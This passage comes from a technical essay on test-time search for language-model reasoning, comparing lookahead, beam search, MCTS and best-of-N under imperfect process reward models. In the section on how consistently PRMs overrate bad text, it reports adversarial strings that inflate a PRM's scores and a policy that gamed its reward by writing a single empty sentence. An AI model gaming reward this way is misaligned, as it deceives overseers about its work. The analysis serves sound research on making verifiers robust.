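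The argument from expected values considers only the chance that the *policy* finishes correctly, but a search that continues to choose among steps can do better than the policy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case where beam search fails even with exact values. The search follows exact averages over the policy's continuations, and by the halfway point it has dropped every solution that starts with the right token, unless the beam is extremely wide. For a text of 20 tokens, a beam of 512 still fails.

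The noise of lookahead can help in such cases. If the one-place beam in the example uses exact scores after its first choice, A leads to A1 at 0.80 and B leads to B1 at 0.60. Picking A half of the time then gives 0.70 on average, compared with 0.60 for always picking B. With many candidates, noisy lookahead also tends to favour steps whose continuations vary widely, and a search can use that variety. But a beam of two gets the same benefit more reliably by keeping both A and B.

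### What changes at temperature 0

The 2024 test used greedy rollouts, which have no sampling error. But the equation above holds for an average over sampled paths, and the greedy path is only one of them. Even with an exact PRM, the lookahead score therefore differs from *V(s)* by a fixed amount, which is the value of the greedy path's endpoint minus the average value of the sampled paths' endpoints.

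This amount varies from candidate to candidate. Suppose the policy writes A1 after A with probability 0.51 and A2 with probability 0.49. A greedy lookahead scores A at 0.80 every time, so A always beats B. If the probabilities are reversed, A scores 0.10 every time and always loses. The true value of A is about 0.45 in both cases. The error is as large as before, but more rollouts can no longer average it out.

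The error is smaller when the policy strongly prefers one continuation. If it generates A1 90% of the time, the value of A is 0.73 and the greedy endpoint scores 0.80. An exact PRM's score for A would already reflect this preference, so lookahead would again add little.

In the 2024 test, the search sampled several continuations of each surviving step, so it generally didn't follow the greedy path it had scored. Greedy lookahead would be more informative if the policy also finished the solution at temperature 0, because a PRM trained on sampled rollouts doesn't predict whether that one ending is correct.

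### Does the result carry over to MCTS?

Snell and colleagues call lookahead search a special case of MCTS and "largely representative" of how such methods would work at test time. They argue that the random elements of MCTS encourage exploration, which is mostly useful for learning a value function, and they already have a trained PRM. *LATTS* (2025) repeats this view and describes lookahead as a deterministic form of MCTS that focuses on exploitation.

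Exploration still matters at test time, even when there is nothing to learn about the scorer. In the earlier MCTS example, the scores were exact, but the search returned to A only because of the bonus for neglected steps. Lookahead search has no such bonus and, like beam search, prunes steps permanently.

Lookahead scores every candidate with one rollout of the same length. MCTS averages scores over repeated visits, so a lucky path counts for less as the visits add up, and it uses more of its compute on steps that look promising or uncertain. The two methods are similar only when compute is so limited that MCTS evaluates each step about once.

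The compute explanation doesn't apply to MCTS in general either. MCTS can score a new partial solution directly with the PRM, without generating text that it will discard, and a test of lookahead rollouts can't show that this version is inefficient. Among the tree searches that Cinquin and colleagues compared, MCTS that used PRM scores only for finished solutions had the best average rank, although none beat best-of-N.

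### Deeper search with imperfect scores

Researchers knew long before language models that searching deeper can lead to worse decisions. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed this for programs that search certain game trees by scoring positions several moves ahead and working backwards, assuming both players choose their best moves.

A small calculation shows how looking further ahead can make a program's verdicts less accurate. Suppose every position offers two moves, and the player to move can force a win in 62% of positions at every depth, independently of one another. If the program misjudges 5% of the positions it scores, its verdict is wrong 6% of the time when it works back from positions one move ahead, and about 11% of the time when it works back from four moves ahead. The errors accumulate because overrating a single move is enough to make a lost position look won.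 Programs for real games such as chess usually do benefit from searching deeper. The common explanation is that neighbouring positions in those games have similar values and that positions near the end are easier to judge.

Errors can't build up in this way in the lookahead of Snell and colleagues, because reasoning search has no opponent and their lookahead doesn't choose among continuations. A closer parallel comes from reinforcement learning. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a tree search to agents that already played Atari games very well. The search tried every sequence of actions up to a given depth in an exact simulator, scored the final states with the agent's own value network, and chose the first action of the best sequence. In many games the agents did worse with the search than without it, and sometimes no better than random play.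 The drop was largest at a depth of one.

In one frame of the game Breakout, the ball is falling and the agent should move left. The value network ranks left highest when it scores the actions directly. When the search looks one step ahead, however, the network overrates the states that follow the other moves, which were rare in its training data, and the search moves right. The agent and its one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and about 2% in Frostbite, the game with the largest drop.

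Hallak and colleagues attribute the decline to the network's larger errors in states its policy seldom visits. The search picks the highest score among many, so it favours branches with large errors. In their model, these branches' unfair advantage grows roughly with $\sqrt{d \log A}$, where *d* is the depth and *A* the number of actions. Deeper searches also include more of the simulator's exact rewards and give less weight to the network's estimate, which explains why a depth of one did the most harm. When they subtracted an estimate of this advantage, scaled by a tuned multiplier, scores rose steadily with depth and often more than doubled at a depth of four.

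Two differences should protect the 2024 lookahead search from this failure. It follows only one continuation per candidate, so going deeper doesn't give it more scores to choose from. The policy also writes that continuation, and the PRM was trained on the same policy's solutions, so the endpoint should be fairly similar to the PRM's training data. On the other hand, a partial mathematical solution earns no exact rewards along the way, so the score depends entirely on the PRM's estimate at every depth. The Atari result shows that search can make a good agent worse, but its mechanism would affect plain beam search at least as much as this form of lookahead.

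Hallak and colleagues also trained new agents with the search switched on from the start. These agents needed no correction, and most did better with a deeper search. In Space Invaders, the score rose from 675 at a depth of one to 2,550 at a depth of four after the same two days of training. Snell and colleagues suggest in the 2025 version that lookahead might improve if MCTS ran during the PRM's training. They didn't test this, but the results from Hallak and colleagues give it some support.

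### Has anyone repeated the test?

No published work appears to have replicated the lookahead result. Snell and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper that two other groups, Beeching and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, independently reproduced its "main findings" with open models. They connect these reproductions to their central claim that extra computation at test time can do more than a larger model, not to lookahead.

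Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) didn't test lookahead search in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. Citing Snell and colleagues, they left it out as inefficient because it samples several steps ahead, and they left out MCTS for the same reason. Their work therefore can't confirm the result, and it extends the conclusion to MCTS, which the 2024 experiment didn't include.

*$S^3$* (2026) later tested a different kind of lookahead in a search with a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises many positions of a text instead of writing strictly from left to right. With compute for eight sequences, lookahead without a verifier solved 26.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 28.2% for a vote among eight independent sequences. Lookahead combined with verifier scores solved 30.2%. Both lookahead results differ from the vote by ten problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

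The order of beam search and lookahead may depend on the models, so a result from one PRM and one family of policies may not generalise. Liu and colleagues didn't test lookahead, but they found that the order of beam search and best-of-N changed across several PRMs and policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On MATH-500, best-of-N usually did better than search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, while search did better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. Small policies benefited more from search, and with 72-billion-parameter policies best-of-N was the best method at every level of difficulty.

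How strongly the search tends towards very short solutions also depends on the PRM. In a case study by Liu and colleagues, one RLHFlow PRM gave high scores to short responses and led beam search to wrong answers. Another PRM, with the same base model but different training data, led it to longer responses with correct answers. Lookahead would probably favour steps that lead to a quick ending with the first PRM, but might not with the second.

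## Are rollouts harder for search to exploit than a learned model?

In the earlier example, step A2 has a true value of 0.10, but a PRM that overrates tidy arithmetic scores it 0.70. The PRM makes the same mistake on every step of this kind, so a search that samples enough candidates will find such steps and keep them. Eight rollouts checked against the known answer can also overrate A2, but they score it above 0.60 only about once in 2,300 attempts. These errors are independent from one step to the next, and more rollouts make them rarer.

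This argument for rollouts assumes that PRMs have errors consistent enough for a search to find, and that something reliable checks the end of each rollout. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good, though it varies between models. The second assumption usually doesn't hold at test time.

### How consistently PRMs overrate bad text

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested open PRMs under increasing pressure. Two of them, the Skywork PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for errors. The mildest test compared the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models before and after an edit:

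| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

When the question was swapped for a different one, neither PRM's average score fell by more than about a third of the scale, even though a solution to a different question is worthless. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork detects swapped questions and Qwen misses them, but these averages don't fit that claim, so it is unclear which PRM has which weakness.

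Next, Tiwari and colleagues used the PRMs' gradients to find strings of 100 tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised each string on eight solutions and tried it on eight others. The average score from the smaller Skywork model rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. Only the smallest model failed badly, even though this test is a worst case, since a policy would hardly ever write such strings.

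The last test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems with PRM scores as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

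A policy that small had little chance of solving these problems anyway, and training exerts more pressure than search, which can only choose among texts that the policy already writes. But policies do write empty sentences like that one. A PRM that scores steps for errors has no basis for giving such a sentence a low score, so search guided by that PRM may choose it over a useful step that could be wrong. Rollouts would score the sentence about the same as the problem alone, because it adds nothing. The short and repetitive solutions that Snell and colleagues found suggest that search can exploit similar weaknesses.

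PRMs may also err more often by scoring steps too high, which is the kind of error that search exploits. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs of several designs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It traces this partly to training data in which labels for correct steps outnumber the others, because even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error. Models that score whole answers have similar weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness, and found severe failures on particular kinds of exploit. A search that scores finished rollouts with such a model would inherit those failures.

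### Lucky winners

Rollout scores can mislead a search even with a perfect check at the end. Suppose it compares 16 steps that all have a value of 0.50. The highest of their 16 scores is well above 0.50 unless each step gets a great many rollouts:

| Rollouts per step | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.56 |

The inflation doesn't harm the choice here because all 16 steps are equally good, but it does when one step is better than the rest. If one step has a value of 0.60 and the others stay at 0.50, a search using eight rollouts per step picks the better one only about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for choosing at random.

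Running new rollouts from the highest-scoring step can reveal whether its score was due to luck. If all the candidate steps have a true success rate of 0.50, eight new rollouts from the winner average 0.50, whatever the first eight gave. The program has to score the new rollouts separately, because pooling them with the first eight gives 0.65 and leaves half of the inflation in place. Retesting only the top four of 16 candidates increases the number of rollouts by a quarter. MCTS does some of this retesting automatically by visiting steps repeatedly.

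A deterministic PRM gives the same step the same score every time. A program could reword the step and score it again, which removes errors that depend on style. Tiwari and colleagues tried this with the policy they had trained on Skywork's scores. On new problems, the original policy's solutions scored 0.25 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.64. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.47, which removed 43% of the gain. The rest remained, although the policy still solved almost none of its training problems.

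### What remains at the endpoint

An endpoint scorer's own errors don't average out over many rollouts. Suppose 10% of the rollouts from A2 end with the correct sum, 2632, another 60% end with 2317, and the rest end with various other numbers. With many rollouts, A2's score then settles at a different level under each scorer:

| Endpoint scorer | Score of A2 after many rollouts |
|---|---|
| Known answer | 0.10 |
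| Learned model that gives 0.90 to correct solutions, 0.70 to those ending in 2317 and 0.20 to the rest | 0.57 |
| Vote among rollouts from A2 alone | 0.60 |
| Vote among equally many rollouts from A1, A2, B1 and B2 | 0.10 |

Even the known answer leaves something to exploit if the reasoning matters, since a solution can reach the right number by a wrong route.

With a learned scorer, the exploitable error moves from the unfinished step to the finished solution. This may help, because some mistakes are easier to see once there is an answer, but sampling can't remove what is left. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove a similar limit for a search that ranks unfinished solutions by their estimated probability under the policy and uses a reward model only on finished ones. They bound the loss compared with always returning the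 best answer by the sum of two parts. One is the chance that pruning discards the best solution, which shrinks exponentially as the search takes more samples per step. The other comes from the reward model. Apart from a term for its error on the best solution itself, this part is

$$2\sqrt{C\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the policy's solutions and *C* is 1 divided by the probability that the policy writes the best solution. Neither more samples nor a wider beam reduces it. Take a typical error of 0.1 and a policy that writes each correct token with probability 0.8. For a solution of five tokens the bound is 0.35. For 20 tokens it is 1.86, which guarantees nothing, since the loss can't exceed 1. The bound describes the worst case, but He and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really grows at this rate. Their guarantee for the pruning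 part requires the correct opening to be more probable than any other opening of the same length, so it doesn't cover problems on which the policy favours a wrong approach.

When rollouts are scored by vote, search can still exploit a popular wrong answer. If each step's own rollouts vote, A2 scores 0.60 and overtakes B2, whose most common answer is correct but accounts for only half of its rollouts. Pooling the votes from all four steps fixes this, because the correct answer, 2632, is the most common overall. Pooling protects less as the search concentrates on fewer branches, and once most of the rollouts come from A2, the wrong answer, 2317, wins the pooled vote too. Pooling doesn't help at all on a problem where the policy makes the same mistake from nearly every opening.

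When tests score the rollouts, the remaining error comes from wrong programs that pass. If one wrong program in 50 passes, a score averaged over rollouts rises by at most 0.02. But the program search of Zhang and colleagues keeps the best result instead of the average. At that rate, the chance that at least one wrong program passes is 15% among eight and 87% among 100, so more rollouts increase exploitation when the search keeps the best result.

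### How wide a search can a scorer support?

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* offers a formula for how much error a search can tolerate. It considers *n* candidates, one right and the others wrong. The right one is better by a gap Δ, and each score contains an independent random error of typical size σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

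For 16 candidates this is 2.33σ. The exact figure is about 1.74σ, so the formula is pessimistic for small searches. Setting the inflation equal to the gap gives the largest pool that the paper considers useful:

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the typical error is as large as the gap, the limit is two candidates. The limit rises to eight when the error is half the gap, and to 91 when it is a third. Small improvements in a scorer therefore allow a much wider search.

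The paper applies the formula to learned scorers, but it also shows what rollouts with a perfect check can achieve. For steps with values of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.24/*K*, so the limit becomes $1 + e^{K/12}$:

| Rollouts per step | Largest useful pool |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 32 | 15 |
| 64 | 208 |

This is the strongest version of the case for rollouts, because a PRM's σ is fixed once training ends. The case still depends on the endpoint, since the gap is negative if the scorer favours the worse step on average.

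The paper's assumptions don't imply its prediction that a search with more candidates than the limit will do worse than no search. If errors are independent and equal in size, the right candidate still gets the top score more often than any particular wrong one, so choosing the top-scoring candidate is always better than picking one at random. Chance error can make most of a search useless, but a scorer does worse than random choice only if it systematically favours wrong candidates.

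The experiments compared two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions on ten subjects from mathematics to medicine. One scorer was perplexity, which ranks a solution higher the more probable it is under the policy. The other was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd. A beam of width *k* kept *k* partial solutions and sampled *k* continuations of each:

| Policy | Scorer | Single sample | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
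| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The results fit the prediction that a better scorer supports a wider search, but they don't test the formula, because the experiments didn't measure Δ or σ. The experiments also didn't find the width at which the PRM stops helping, since the widest beam was four. The two declines with perplexity are at most about one and a half standard errors. If they are real, they suggest that the scorer favours wrong text, whereas the theory assumes random noise. A beam of width 4 also generates 16 candidates at each step, compared with one for a single sample, so the gains don't show that search is the best use of the extra text.

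The paper looks more closely at biology questions, where Mistral with perplexity scored 63.0% with a single sample and 59.7% at width 4. In 25 cases the single sample was right and the wider search was wrong, and the wrong solution consistently had the higher score. This is weak evidence that the score favours wrong answers, because a search for high scores usually ends on a higher-scoring solution, correct or not. The gaps between scores are more informative. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart, when scores typically lay between −2 and −7, so the ranking was often close to arbitrary. A developer can check for small gaps without knowing the correct answers.

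*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also found that the effect of search width depends on the scorer. With 4, 8 and 12 continuations per partial solution, results varied more for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels than for the propagation model. The propagation model's lead was clearest in the wider searches.

### Errors that similar steps share

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* justifies its assumption of independent errors on the grounds that the search samples and scores each candidate separately. This reasoning is sound for rollouts, because even two identical steps get different random continuations, and luck with one has no effect on the other. But a PRM's error depends on the step's text, so two wordings of the same wrong idea will probably get nearly the same inflated score.

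A wider beam offers much less protection against PRM errors when candidates share them. Suppose a step leads to 60 dead ends and one promising candidate, and the PRM has a 5% chance of overrating each dead end enough to rank it above the promising one. If the errors are independent, a beam of one loses the promising candidate 95% of the time. A beam of four loses it only 35% of the time, because the PRM must overrate at least four dead ends. But if the 60 dead ends are 15 ideas in four wordings each, and the PRM overrates all four wordings or none, either beam loses the promising candidate 54% of the time, because a single overrated idea is enough to fill a beam of four.

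Joo and Klabjan treat the two kinds of error separately. In analyzing chance error, they assume that it shrinks as a solution gets longer, but the risk of losing every path to a correct answer still accumulates because the search faces it at every step. If that risk is 5% per step, the search still has a path to a correct answer after 10 steps about 60% of the time, and after 20 steps about 36% of the time.

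For shared errors they propose a different rule for choosing which partial solutions to keep. The search adds up the scores of a possible selection and subtracts a penalty that grows with the similarity of its members:

$$\text{total score} - B\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}}$$

Here $k_{ij}$ is the similarity of two selected candidates, from 0 to 1, and *B* reflects how wrong the PRM might be. Suppose the search must keep two of three candidates. The first two are near-copies with scores of 0.80 and 0.78, and the third is unrelated and scores 0.65. With *B* = 0.3, the near-copies together get 1.58 − 0.60 = 0.98, while the best candidate and the unrelated one get 1.45 − 0.42 = 1.03. The search keeps the second pair, so the same PRM error can't distort both scores.

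Joo and Klabjan report that this rule improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives they tried in 14 of 16 settings, without retraining or rollouts. The rule limits the damage when the PRM overrates an idea, but it can't be used to identify which idea is overrated.

Calibration doesn't make a PRM's errors independent either. After Park and colleagues retrained a PRM, its errors were roughly centred on zero, but only on average over many steps and problems. If the PRM overrates a step, it does so every time it scores that step.

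### Correct paths that scorers discard

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured what happens when such a search gets larger. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which just writes independent solutions, using policies of 7 billion parameters and either an OVM or a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd. Their measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems. In the last column, training left out all problems of the hardest level:

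| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| OVM | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Beam search starts ahead of independent sampling but ends well behind it, and the final gap is mostly wider on harder problems. This is despite the comparison favouring beam search, which wrote eight candidates for each one it kept, so its 32 finished solutions took roughly eight times as much text as 32 independent ones.

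Coverage counts a set of 32 solutions as a success if any of them is correct, even if no available scorer would pick that one out, so it can be higher than the accuracy of a system that has to return one answer. Variety also raises coverage, and the members of a beam often share their opening steps, so beam search would probably lose some coverage even with exact scores. Coverage equals single-answer accuracy when an exact checker can pick the correct solution, as in formal theorem proving.

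Yu and colleagues used rollouts to find out why OVM-guided searches failed. The searches kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. The researchers completed every candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as valid if any completion reached the known answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failed searches produced valid candidates at some step but kept none of them. In the rest, the policy produced no valid candidate at some step.

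These percentages probably overstate the share of failures that the scorer causes, because luck also affects the labels. Suppose all 64 candidates at some step have a value of 0.01. With sixteen rollouts, each candidate has a 15% chance of being marked valid, so nine or ten are marked valid by luck. In 28% of such cases, none of the eight candidates that the search keeps is marked valid, and the analysis records a selection failure even though there was nothing better to select. Hard problems, where most failures occur, have many steps like this.

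Yu and colleagues also tried two remedies and measured how much more often a selection kept at least one valid candidate. One was to finish each candidate with a single rollout, score the result with the same OVM and rank by that score alone. The other was to choose candidates at random, with only a mild preference for high scores:

| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
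| One rollout, scored by the same OVM | +1.8 | +1.7 | +2.5 |
| Random choice, mild preference for high scores | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 |

The OVM was trained on labels of 0 and 1, so its scores should mostly lie in that range. If so, the best candidate was at most about 10% more likely to be drawn than the worst. Outside GSM8K, this nearly random selection worked better than running rollouts and scoring them with the same OVM, probably because the OVM's top eight candidates are often variants of one idea, while a random eight covers several. However, these figures measure whether individual selections kept a valid candidate, which is easier than finishing with a correct answer, so they don't show how complete searches would perform.

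### Backtracking from overrated steps

A search can also recover from an overrated step by abandoning it when later scores are worse. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* analyses a method of this kind, which aims to sample from the policy's correct solutions in proportion to how often the policy writes them. A simple way to do this draws each next step with a probability proportional to the policy's probability times the learned score. This works perfectly if the scores are exact, but small errors build up over a long text.

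In one of the paper's examples, the policy writes the letters a, b and c equally often, and a text is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the learned model overrates texts that end in a by 10%. The sampler then writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This adds two or three a's to a text of 100 letters, which is well within normal variation. It adds 238 to a text of 10,000 letters, which is nearly five standard deviations, so almost every text of that length is atypical. In another example, the score reflects only the steps before the latest one, so it doesn't help choose the current step, and the sampler does no better than the policy alone.

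The paper's method, VGB, walks both forward and backward through the tree of partial solutions. It weights each possible next step by the policy's probability times that step's score, and it weights going back by the score of the current partial solution. At A2, the weight for going back is the inflated score of 0.70. If the scores of the steps after A2 are correct, their weights add up to A2's true value, 0.10, so the walk goes back with probability 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or 88%. With the correct score of 0.10, it would go back half of the time. An inflated score makes the walk enter a step more often, but also leave it more often in the same proportion. Over a long run, these errors cancel out, and how often the walk visits each finished solution depends on the policy and the final check.

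This result requires a perfect final check and intermediate scores that are never wrong by more than a fixed factor. The number of moves that guarantees a good result grows with the square of the solution's length and the fourth power of that factor, and the walk may need several runs to end on a finished solution. For A2 the factor is 7, which multiplies the moves by about 2,400. For a step with a true value of 0.001 and a score of 0.70, the factor is 700 and the multiplier is about 240 billion. These multipliers come from an upper bound, but they show that the theory covers moderate errors much better than the extreme ones that a wide search tends to find.

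The experiments were small. On strings of brackets, VGB achieved a better combination of accuracy and variety than the methods it was compared with. When a half-billion-parameter language model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the desired range of lengths more closely than the simple sampler did, with an error of 70 versus 92, and the two were about equal on other measures. Most of these gains required extra computation.

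Without a perfect final check, VGB can't fully correct the errors. It then guarantees only that the walk gives typical correct solutions a reasonable share of its visits, and a further best-of-N selection has to choose among them.

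## What do other comparisons find when the answer cannot be checked?

Cinquin and colleagues compared beam search, MCTS and best-of-N on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2025. All three methods used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to generate solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score them. Their beam search keeps four partial solutions, samples six continuations of each and scores these without first completing them. Their MCTS applies the PRM only after a full rollout.

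### Full rollouts scored by a learned model

Greedy search in this table is beam search that keeps only one partial solution. The last column shows how many independent solutions best-of-N could generate with the same number of tokens as each method.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens relative to best-of-8 | Independent solutions for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1 | 8 |
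| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 1 | 8 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 | 5 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 2.3 | 18 |
| Beam search, two scoring rules | 71.8% and 71.9% | 2.5 and 2.6 | 20 |
| MCTS with full rollouts | 71.2% | 10.9 | 87 |

No search beat best-of-8 on average, although the differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the searches, because MCTS generated eleven times as much text as best-of-8. Matching MCTS in tokens would require best-of-87, which Cinquin and colleagues didn't run. A larger sample might not have helped much with this PRM, since it would also contain more wrong solutions for the PRM to overrate.

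MCTS's average is low because of one problem set, MMLU-STEM, a collection of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. MCTS solved 31.7% of them and best-of-8 solved 74.0%. The gap is far smaller on every other set, so a technical fault seems more likely than a weakness of the method. Over the other 22 sets, MCTS averages 73.0%, best-of-8 72.6% and the better beam search 71.8%. On those sets, applying the PRM after a full rollout instead of before one raised the average by about one percentage point and used more than four times as many tokens.

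Even that point is uncertain. MCTS beat best-of-8 on 10 of the 23 sets, lost on 11 and tied on two. Its largest leads include ten points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where ten points is three of the 30 problems.

The greedy searches test the PRM's step scores more directly. If the PRM ranked next steps correctly, sampling more candidates and taking the highest-scoring one should help. Going from 6 to 20 candidates per step more than tripled the tokens, but accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also built a search that estimates, at each step, how much one more candidate would raise the best score so far, and stops sampling when the expected gain falls below a set threshold. Its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4%, both significantly below best-of-8.

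Best-first search did much worse. It always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, so it can return to an early step whenever later ones score lower. It used about eight times the tokens of best-of-8, reached a final answer on only 53% to 57% of problems, and solved 46% to 48%.

Cinquin and colleagues also point out that at least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, and they take the PRM's failure to find it as evidence that the PRM estimates value poorly. But that seven-point gap shows that the PRM scores finished solutions imperfectly, which limits both best-of-8 and MCTS. The greedy results are better evidence of how well it scores unfinished solutions.

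An older result is more favourable to full rollouts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both as the policy and, after separate training, as the scorer. The scorer reads a finished solution and answers whether it is correct, and the probability it gives to "Yes" becomes the score. Their MCTS runs several full rollouts from each new step and averages their scores. They tested it on 500 problems from each of four benchmarks:

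| Benchmark | One solution | Best-of-100 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 58.3% | 69.0% | 70.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 38.5% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.2% | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| College Math | 39.0% | 43.0% | 44.8% |

The tree search scored higher on all four, by 2.5 points on average. With 2,000 problems in total, the standard error of that difference is at most about 1.5 points, so the lead is probably real. But it may not come from the search, because the tree search also had a calculator that checked each equation. A calculator should help most on GSM-Hard, which consists of grade-school problems with awkwardly large numbers. Best-of-100 gained almost nothing there over a single solution.

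In the tree search, Jiang and colleagues also mixed the learned score with the share of all rollouts so far that ended in the same answer. Like a pooled vote, this helps only while the rollouts are spread over several branches. For example, the earlier scorer gives 0.90 to solutions ending in the correct sum, 2632, and 0.70 to those ending in 2317. If the two parts have equal weight and the rollouts are spread equally over A1, A2, B1 and B2, the combined scores are 0.70 for 2632 and 0.43 for 2317. If all the rollouts come from A2, the scores are 0.50 and 0.65, so the wrong answer scores higher. Jiang and colleagues found agreement most accurate on easier questions, which fits this pattern.

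Qi and colleagues' MCTS method, rStar, relies on agreement alone and has no trained scorer. Cinquin and colleagues describe its successor, rStar-Math, and the AlphaZero-like search TS-LLM as using MCTS to produce high-scoring solutions, then training both the policy and the scorer on them. Any gain from these systems reflects the combined effects of a better policy, a better scorer and the search, so it doesn't show which way of scoring steps is better.

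### Why early scores predict the outcome less well

Cinquin and colleagues blame the weak search results on unreliable scores far from the answer. They found that the correlation between the PRM's score for a step and whether the solution ended correctly was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Because the correlation was weaker at the earlier steps, this finding doesn't suggest that scores get worse as a solution gets longer, although the abstract describes it as reliability falling with reasoning depth.

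Some decline is unavoidable, because the outcome is still open at an early step. Let *z* be 1 if the solution ends correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar p$ be the overall share of correct solutions. Of the partial solutions with value *V*, a share *V* end correctly, so the covariance of *V* and *z* equals the variance of *V*. The correlation of an exact value with the outcome is then

$$\mathrm{corr}(V, z) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}}$$

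The variance of *V* grows as a solution proceeds, because each step further determines the outcome. In the example, the values after the first step are 0.45 and 0.55, and their correlation with the outcome is 0.10. After the second step, the values are 0.80, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.50, and the correlation is 0.51. At the final answer, every value is 0 or 1 and the correlation is 1. Although the scores are perfect at every step, their correlation with the outcome is 90% lower after the first step than at the final answer.

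No score computed from a partial solution can correlate better with the outcome than that solution's exact value does. Ten steps before the end, this maximum correlation is somewhere between 0.37 and 1 in Cinquin and colleagues' data, so the PRM could be close to it. Near the end, the maximum is close to 1, but the PRM reaches only about 0.5. This is clearer evidence of a problem with the PRM than the result ten steps before the end, and it again comes from nearly complete solutions.

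The two figures also come from different sets of solutions. Independent solutions in this test averaged 9.7 steps, so only the longer ones have a step that is ten steps from the end, and those probably belong to harder problems. This PRM's filtered training labels also make it lean towards judging whether a step is correct. It should give a sound early step a high score even if the policy fails later, which lowers the correlation even though the score is not a mistake.

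The correlations were higher on GSM8K and MATH, where the PRM's training problems came from, than on the other sets. Cinquin and colleagues interpret this as poor generalisation. They may well be right, but by the formula above, the ceiling also depends on how much the true values vary within a problem set, which differs between easy and hard sets.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite trend in PPO's value networks, whose errors grew towards the end of a solution. Both findings can hold because the comparisons measure different things. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared each score with the success rate of 256 rollouts, which removes the uncertainty about the outcome. If a scorer's typical random error triples from 0.05 after the first step of the example to 0.15 after the second, its correlation with the outcome still rises from 0.07 to 0.44, because the true values spread out faster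 than the errors grow. Only a comparison with rollout success rates at each distance from the answer could show whether this PRM's early scores are its least accurate.

### Simulated futures without a reward model

Some searches run rollouts without a trained model to score them. *φ-Decoding* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy itself to score its simulated futures by two signals. The search keeps four partial solutions and samples four next steps for each. It drops steps whose probability under the policy is more than one standard deviation below the average, then has the policy simulate how each remaining step would continue.

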